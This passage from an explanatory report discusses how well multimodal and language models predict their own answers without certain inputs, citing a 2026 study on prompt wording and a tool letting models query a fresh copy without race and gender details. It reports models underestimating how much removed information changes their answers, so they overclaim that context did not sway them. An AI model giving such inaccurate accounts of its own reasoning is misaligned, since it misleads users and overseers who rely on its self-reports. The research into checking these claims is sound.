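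The wording of the question affects such predictions too. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that work with images and text to predict how their answer would change if they were given a withheld input. The original prompt included a remark that they should expect to repeat their current answer if the input would add nothing. Removing that remark raised the median predicted rate of change on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across the alternative wordings, answers still changed more often than the models predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons. If models also underestimate the effect of removing information, they will claim too often that they would have given the same answer without it.

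A model can test what it would have answered without the context instead of guessing. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool to ask a fresh copy of themselves the same question without the biasing details, so that the model could run the paired-prompt test itself. When asked what they would have decided without knowing someone's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen used it 8% of the time. A system could run the copy automatically and tell the user, for instance, that the document states the answer and that the model also gave it in four out of four runs without the document. Both statements are easy to check, and neither is a claim about which source produced the original answer.
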